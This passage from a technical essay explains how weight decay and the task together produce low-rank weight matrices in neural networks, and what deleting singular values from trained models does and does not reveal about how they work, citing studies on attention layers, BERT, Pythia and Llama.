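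Without a penalty, the last layer only has to satisfy WH = Y, where H contains its input features and Y the targets. For any W of full rank, the solutions are

H = W⁺Y + (I − W⁺W)Z,

where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W and Z is arbitrary. The second term lies entirely in directions that W maps to zero. The features can therefore contain any amount of irrelevant variation without changing the predictions, and only a penalty gives training a reason to remove it.

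Leftover initial weights could also contribute to the result. At the initial learning rate, with the usual software convention for decay, 250 epochs would leave about 68% of each initial weight at λ = 0.00005, 2% at 0.0005 and almost nothing at 0.005. More would have remained in practice because the schedule lowered the learning rate. With weaker decay, these random weights may therefore have hidden some of the alignment.

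### Why the task and the decay both matter

A network with one hidden layer shows how the two effects combine. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues proved that, for normally distributed inputs, SGD with weight decay makes the first-layer weights converge to the subspace on which the target depends. The central step is short. Let the network be

f(x) = Σ aᵢφ(wᵢ·x),

with a smooth function φ, and let the target y depend on x only through k directions. With squared error, the gradient for wᵢ is the average of h(x)x, where h(x) = (f(x) − y)aᵢφ′(wᵢ·x). For standard normal inputs, integration by parts shows that this average equals the average gradient of h. Since h changes only along the k target directions and the current weight vectors, the gradient is a combination of those vectors.

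Let W⊥ be the part of the weight matrix perpendicular to the k target directions. With a penalty of (λ/2)‖W‖², gradient flow gives

dW⊥/dt = −(M + λI)W⊥,

where the matrix M depends on the current weights. The data can thus mix, shrink or enlarge what the random initialization put into W⊥, but if W⊥ were zero, it would stay zero. When λ is large enough to outweigh any negative eigenvalues of M, W⊥ shrinks to zero and the rank of W falls to at most k.

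If φ is linear and the output weights aᵢ are fixed, M is the rank-one matrix aaᵀ. In a layer of 100 neurons without weight decay, one combination of the rows of W⊥ shrinks to zero, while 99 independent combinations keep their initial values. Their effects cancel at the output, so the network can compute the right function with a full-rank first layer. Weight decay removes all but the k target directions, which the task determines.

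### Attention with a target of known rank

Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions*, derive the whole spectrum of a simplified attention layer trained on a target of known rank. The layer has one head and uses the same matrix W for queries and keys. Its tokens are random vectors, and its targets come from a similar layer with a known matrix S₀. In the limit of long token vectors and many examples, the spectrum of the learned matrix, suitably scaled, is that of

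η ReLU(S₀ + δZ − εI).

Here Z is a random symmetric matrix, η is a scale factor, and ReLU sets negative eigenvalues to zero. The noise level δ reflects the limited amount of data, and the threshold ε comes from the L2 penalty. The result has only a proof sketch, but simulations with Adam agreed closely with it.

The formula lets us vary the task and the regularizer separately. Suppose the token vectors have length 200 and δ = 1. The noise eigenvalues then range from −2 to 2, and the noise moves a target eigenvalue s > 1 to s + 1/s, a standard result for random matrices. Target eigenvalues of 4, 3 and 2 therefore appear at 4.25, 3.33 and 2.5. The table gives the rank of the learned matrix for two targets.

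| Non-zero target eigenvalues | ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 2.2 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 101 | about 40 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 3, 2 | about 102 | about 42 | 3 | 2 |

With a low threshold, the two tasks give almost the same rank, because most of the learned directions are noise. At ε = 2.2, the noise is gone and the rank equals that of the target. At ε = 3, the penalty has also removed a direction that the task uses. An experiment that changes the task at a single low λ could therefore wrongly suggest that the task hardly affects the rank. (In the theory, the data, the target and λ jointly determine δ and ε, so real training can't set them independently as this example does.)

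A bias toward low rank helps in this model because the target has low rank. When the target's rank p₀ is much smaller than the token length d, the layer needs a number of examples proportional to dp₀. Learning the whole attention matrix directly, with an ordinary squared penalty, requires a number of examples proportional to d². For d = 200 and p₀ = 3, dp₀ is 600 and d² is 40,000.

The target also affects the shape of the learned spectrum. If the target's eigenvalues fall off as a power law, the learned spectrum can develop a heavy tail, as in some trained transformers. Boncoraglio and colleagues suggest that the variety of spectra in real attention layers may reflect differences between tasks more than differences in training or architecture. The model has only one head and random tokens, so it can't establish this. When Andriianov and colleagues trained language models on the same text,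 changing the optimizer also changed the rank.

### Deleting half of the singular values

Yunis and colleagues altered the trained networks rather than the task or the regularizer. They deleted either the top or the bottom half of the singular values in every matrix except the last, throughout training in the four networks from their decay experiments, and did not retrain the altered networks. Keeping the top half gave losses close to those of the full network, and the remaining gap narrowed as weight decay increased.

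This shows that the networks could largely do without the weaker half of their singular values. It is less convincing evidence that learning had concentrated in the stronger half, because the two deletions differ greatly in size. In a random square matrix, before any training, the stronger half accounts for about 89% of the sum of squared singular values, so deleting it removes more than eight times as much as deleting the weaker half. A fairer comparison would delete sets of singular directions with equal sums of squares, or add random noise of the same size as the deleted part.

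Deleting individual weights can have a similar effect to deleting singular directions. Yunis and colleagues trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and made a mask that kept only the largest 5% of the final weights. They then reset the network to an early point in training and retrained it with the other weights held at zero. The mask preserved the strongest singular directions of the final matrices. Random masks that kept the same number of weights in each layer did not, and the networks trained with them performed much worse. A sparse network that trains well may therefore work partly because it preserves a low-rank structure.

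### When small singular values matter

A small singular value can have a large effect if the layer's inputs are large in its direction. When a truncation removes singular values sₖ with input directions vₖ, the average squared change in the layer's output is

Σ sₖ² E[(vₖ·x)²],

where E denotes the average over inputs x. A singular value of 0.1 in a direction where the inputs have a typical size of 30 contributes 9 to this sum. A singular value of 1 in a direction where they have a typical size of 1 contributes only 1. The singular values alone therefore don't show which directions are safe to delete.

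Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, found evidence of this in the language models BERT, Pythia and Llama 3.1. They compared each matrix's singular values with the range expected for a random matrix of the same shape, and compared its input directions with the principal directions of the layer's activations. In one of BERT's MLP matrices, singular values both above and below the random range had input directions that overlapped with an activation direction by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best match for a random direction in the same 768-dimensional space would typically be about 0.11.

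The overlap also counts activation directions along which the inputs barely vary, so it doesn't show that a direction matters. Deleting singular values tests this more directly. When Staats and colleagues did this in BERT and Pythia, performance fell most when the deleted values came from the parts of the spectrum that differed from a random matrix, and removing small singular values raised perplexity. In Pythia, the largest singular values began to align with the activations within the first 1,000 training steps, while the smallest did so only late in training.

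Fine-tuning changes which singular values matter for a model's performance. Staats and colleagues found that small singular values could seem unimportant before fine-tuning on a specific task, but that deleting them afterwards significantly reduced performance. They use this to reconcile two earlier findings. Sharma and colleagues (2023) reduced the rank of language models layer by layer and reported that removing small singular values could help. Hsu and colleagues (2022) found that these values can be essential for generalization, but they had fine-tuned their model before reducing its rank. Staats and colleagues infer that truncating a model after alignment training could damage its alignment.

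Any improvement from truncation also matters for interpretability. If deleting a direction makes a model more accurate, that direction was affecting the model's answers, so the truncated model computes a different function from the original.

### What surviving a truncation shows

If a network performs as well after a truncation, the deleted part was not needed for that measure of performance on those test inputs. The remaining directions may still be only part of the network's algorithm, as the Fourier algorithm for addition modulo 113 shows. In an idealized network with five frequencies, deleting eight of the output matrix's ten directions can leave a single frequency. The right answer still gets the highest score for every pair, so accuracy stays at 100%.

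Any of the five frequencies would pass the accuracy test on its own, so a researcher who saw only the accuracy might conclude that the network adds with just one frequency. The test would support five such descriptions, none of them correct for the original network. The loss would reveal the problem, because the best wrong answer now scores almost as high as the right one. Comparing the outputs before and after the truncation would also reveal it.

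Even if the outputs stay the same, the remaining directions only show which information passes through each matrix, not what the nonlinear functions do with it. In the ten-class construction above, the class vectors span only five dimensions, so a linear layer could not turn them into ten independent outputs. The ReLU makes this possible by raising the rank to 10. Besides identifying the five directions, an explanation of how the network produces those outputs would need to describe the computation well enough to predict how the network responds to new inputs or to specific changes in its activations, as Nanda and colleagues' description of the waves did.
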